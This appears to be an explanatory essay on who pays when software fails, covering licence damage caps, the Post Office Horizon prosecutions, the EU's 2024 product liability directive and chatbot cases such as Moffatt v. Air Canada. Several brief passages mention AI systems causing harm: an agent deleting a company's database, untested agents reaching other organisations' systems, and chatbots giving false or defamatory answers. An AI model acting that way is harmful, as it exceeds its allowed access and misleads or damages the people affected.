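In 1993 a construction company, M. A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers who had run into it. Mortenson sued, but in 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

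Software licences usually disclaim warranties, so the seller promises little about whether the program will work. They also cap damages, often at the price paid, and exclude indirect losses such as missed sales. American law generally allows these terms between businesses, but English judges can refuse to enforce a cap they consider unreasonable, as they did in a 1996 case against the computer company ICL. ICL's software had overstated the population of St Albans, so the council set its local tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000, although ICL had £50 million of insurance.

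A customer might sue for negligence to get around the contract, but courts in Britain and America seldom award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. Judges have worried that such claims would have no natural limit. If a payment network fails for a day, for example, shops lose sales, their suppliers lose orders and their staff lose shifts. Judges also reason that businesses can bargain over the risk or insure against it.

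Contractual caps on a software vendor's liability often don't cover gross negligence, meaning serious carelessness. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence.

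### The argument for making sellers pay

Critics of these rules argue that they let a software maker choose how reliable its product will be without bearing the cost of that choice. Suppose a firm can remove a fault for $50,000. If it leaves the fault in, there is a 1% chance that customers will lose $20 million, an expected loss of $200,000, so removing the fault is worthwhile overall. But if the licence limits the firm's total payout to $1 million, its own expected cost is only $10,000, and it expects to save $40,000 by shipping the fault. The firm may still remove the fault for fear of losing customers, but this is a weak restraint when buyers can't judge quality in advance.

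Opponents of liability reply that customers would pay for it. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 copies of a spreadsheet program each year at $50. One customer uses it to price a large contract and loses $1 million to a bug. To cover one such loss a year, the firm would have to charge everyone $10 more. Most buyers would pay for protection they don't need, while the customer with the large contract knew the stakes and could have checked the figures. Liability would also slow releases, because firms would want more evidence of care before shipping.

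Small developers have a stronger objection. A large company can buy insurance, but one lawsuit could bankrupt a two-person firm. Someone who gives away an open-source component, which anyone may use and change, has no sales from which to pay damages.

Liability can discourage innovation, as it did with medical implants. In the 1980s DuPont and other firms sold small amounts of plastic to implant makers. When one maker's jaw implants failed and it went bankrupt, patients sued the suppliers, and several suppliers left the market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that this led to a large fall in new implant designs. Across American manufacturing, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went with more product innovation and very high costs with less. Neither study covered software, but together they suggest that the effect of liability on innovation depends heavily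 on who is liable and for how much.

### When courts trusted the computer

A software licence usually warns the customer that the program may contain errors, but English criminal courts have assumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on a computer's record in court to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it, and from 2000 the courts presumed that computers worked.

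The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL, which had become part of the Japanese company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to pay for any shortfall that Horizon showed in their accounts. Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record the transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000 in cash, a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found more than a hundred similar cases over the previous five years.

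Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's records. The prosecutor argued that a system in use at some 14,000 branches had to be fairly robust. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The prosecutor confuses the reliability of the whole system with the reliability of one suspicious record. Suppose 14,000 branches each produced a set of accounts every month, and Horizon created a large false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time, yet it would create about 17 false shortfalls a year. If one subpostmaster in 1,000 stole a similar sum each year, there would be 14 thefts. Software errors would then cause more than half of the large shortfalls.

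According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Appeal courts then began overturning convictions one by one, and on 24 May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more.

The technology news site DIGIT reports the government's view that the Post Office cases went wrong because of deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption about computer evidence would not have prevented. This is partly right, because under section 69 the Post Office could have relied on a certificate from someone responsible for the system. But the presumption made the missing evidence much more damaging. Defendants had to show that Horizon might be faulty before the prosecution had to prove that it worked, and the Post Office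 and Fujitsu held the records defendants needed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission wrongly generalised from breathalysers. A breathalyser does one job, and police can check it against a known sample, whereas Horizon connected thousands of branches and changed constantly. Mason, Bev Littlewood (whose work on testing critical software appears above) and others had earlier proposed that parties relying on a computer system should first disclose its known faults and audit records. That would help defendants more than a certificate would, because they could look for a bug that matched their own accounts.

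### A reform still waiting

In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption was still suitable. Ministers wanted any reform to cover records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an automated fraud detector. They proposed to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, which computers only capture or record. The distinction saves the courts from examining every phone and camera, but it is hard to apply when a phone uses AI to alter a picture while taking it.

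Responses to the government's consultation were due by 15 April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment on computer evidence in the House of Lords on 11 February 2026. Her supporters included two peers who had campaigned for the subpostmasters. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In September 2026, however, the government was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", so reform appears to have been unfinished 17 months after the consultation closed.

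### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has moved further towards making software companies pay. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability.

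A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ordinary unreliability, such as a word processor that freezes every day, does not make a product defective in this sense. A long list of warnings does not make a dangerous product safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, which matters for AI systems that keep learning after release.

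Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose an AI heating controller switches off a family's boiler in January, and the pipes freeze and flood the house. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the controller was defective. If it complies but the system is too complex for the family to prove their case, they need only show that a defect was likely and that it probably caused the flood. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the boiler itself had failed. With a similar duty in the Horizon trials, the Post Office's withholding of records would have weakened the prosecution's case instead of the defendants'.

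The directive covers a narrow range of losses. Applied to failures like those described earlier, it would give these results:

| Failure | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A radiotherapy machine gives a patient an overdose | Yes | Personal injury |
| A photo program deletes a family's only holiday pictures | Yes, for any financial loss | Private data |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No | Data used for work |
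| A chatbot gives the wrong refund policy | No | Purely financial loss |
| A faulty update grounds an airline's flights | No | Only individuals can claim |

Property used partly for work is covered, but data used that way is not. If a defective charging program sets fire to a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it. Data that the owner can restore from a backup for free does not count as a loss. People claiming for damage to privacy or for discrimination have to rely on other laws.

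Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appears after the product leaves its control, but it is liable for defects in its own later updates and for harm that results from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This does not create a general duty to keep updating old software. A court may reduce the damages if the owner negligently failed to install an available fix. The manufacturer is still responsible when an attacker exploits a weakness in the software.

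Companies can still avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. An AI company could hardly use it when a model makes things up, because that failure is already well known. It might have a better case with a kind of failure that no researcher had seen before.

The directive partly meets the objection about open-source software by exempting developers who supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds this free software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. Developers generally lose the exemption if they charge for the software or supply it in exchange for personal data that they use for anything other than improving its security or compatibility. A larger manufacturer can agree not to seek compensation from a small firm that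 sells it software components, but the small firm remains liable to the injured person. Unlike the lawsuits over jaw implants, these rules put most of the cost on companies that have sales and can buy insurance.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares Germany and Austria. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament, and seemed almost certain to be late. The European Commission can begin proceedings against a late state. A directive generally does not create obligations between private parties, so someone injured in Austria in the meantime might have to rely on the old rules or seek compensation from the state.

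### The dispute over AI liability

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Where national law already allowed a claim, the directive could have helped people whose losses the product directive excludes, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

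Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 that split the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, opposed more regulation and said the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar case for the AI Act at a summit the week before.

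The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, but a fine, unlike damages under liability law, does not compensate anyone. Kokalari's point about timing is stronger, because parts of the Act were not yet in force and nobody could know how much harm it would prevent.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing identifies a gap in the law. In 2026, AI agents that companies were still testing reached other organisations' systems. Under the product directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company whose unreleased model damages someone else's computer could therefore try this defence. Even without it, much of the loss would probably fall outside the directive, which does not cover financial losses or losses to businesses.

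### Who pays for an AI agent's mistakes

Someone misled by a chatbot may still have a claim under older law. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement discount. The airline argued that the customer could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal also took it to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

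The loss was purely financial, but courts have long allowed claims over careless statements that people reasonably rely on. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned the company that used the chatbot rather than its developer. Still, the ruling gives businesses a reason to check their chatbots' statements.

Two American cases in 2025 show how much the outcome of a lawsuit over a chatbot can depend on the type of claim. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. In Florida, a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide, to pursue a claim that the chatbot app Character.AI was a defective product. The parties later settled,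 so the courts never decided whether the app was defective.

When agents begin to spend money, contracts will settle many disputes before they reach a court. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The bank's position is reasonable, because it did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell the agent's payments from the customer's. If a customer gives someone access to an account, American rules on electronic payments already treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise.

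The customer may not recover much from the agent's maker either. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an agent that costs $20 a month wrongly spent $3,000 on a non-refundable holiday, the customer could recover at most $240 under terms like these, even if a court found the maker at fault. The bank and the maker have each protected themselves, so the customer, who knows least about how the agent works, pays the remaining $2,760.

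### Evidence that liability changes reliability

Cash machines provide some evidence that whoever pays for a failure takes more care to prevent it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared American and British banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks could leave customers to prove that the machine was wrong, which was almost impossible and put them in much the same position as the subpostmasters. Anderson reported that British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

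Evidence from light aircraft points the other way. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident fell when an aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. Their evidence is stronger than Anderson's because the age limit let them compare similar aircraft just before and after liability ended. But those aircraft had already been built, so the study could not show whether liability had made manufacturers design them better.

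The EU directive creates a similar dividing line. Researchers could compare how often products fail before and after December 2026, and check whether safety improves more in software for households, where manufacturers now face claims, than in software for businesses. They would have to count harmful failures per hour of use rather than lawsuits, because the directive makes it easier to sue, so lawsuits could increase even if the software has not changed. Comparing Germany with Austria would reveal less, since most companies sell the same version in both countries.

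Researchers could usefully compare AI agent makers that accept responsibility for their agents' mistakes with those that leave customers to bear the losses. Makers with better agents may be more willing to accept responsibility, so researchers would need to check whether failures fell after a given company began to do so.

The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and report on its costs, its benefits and the availability of insurance, but it does not have to report failure rates. Unless companies publish records from before December 2026, researchers will have little to compare the new figures with.
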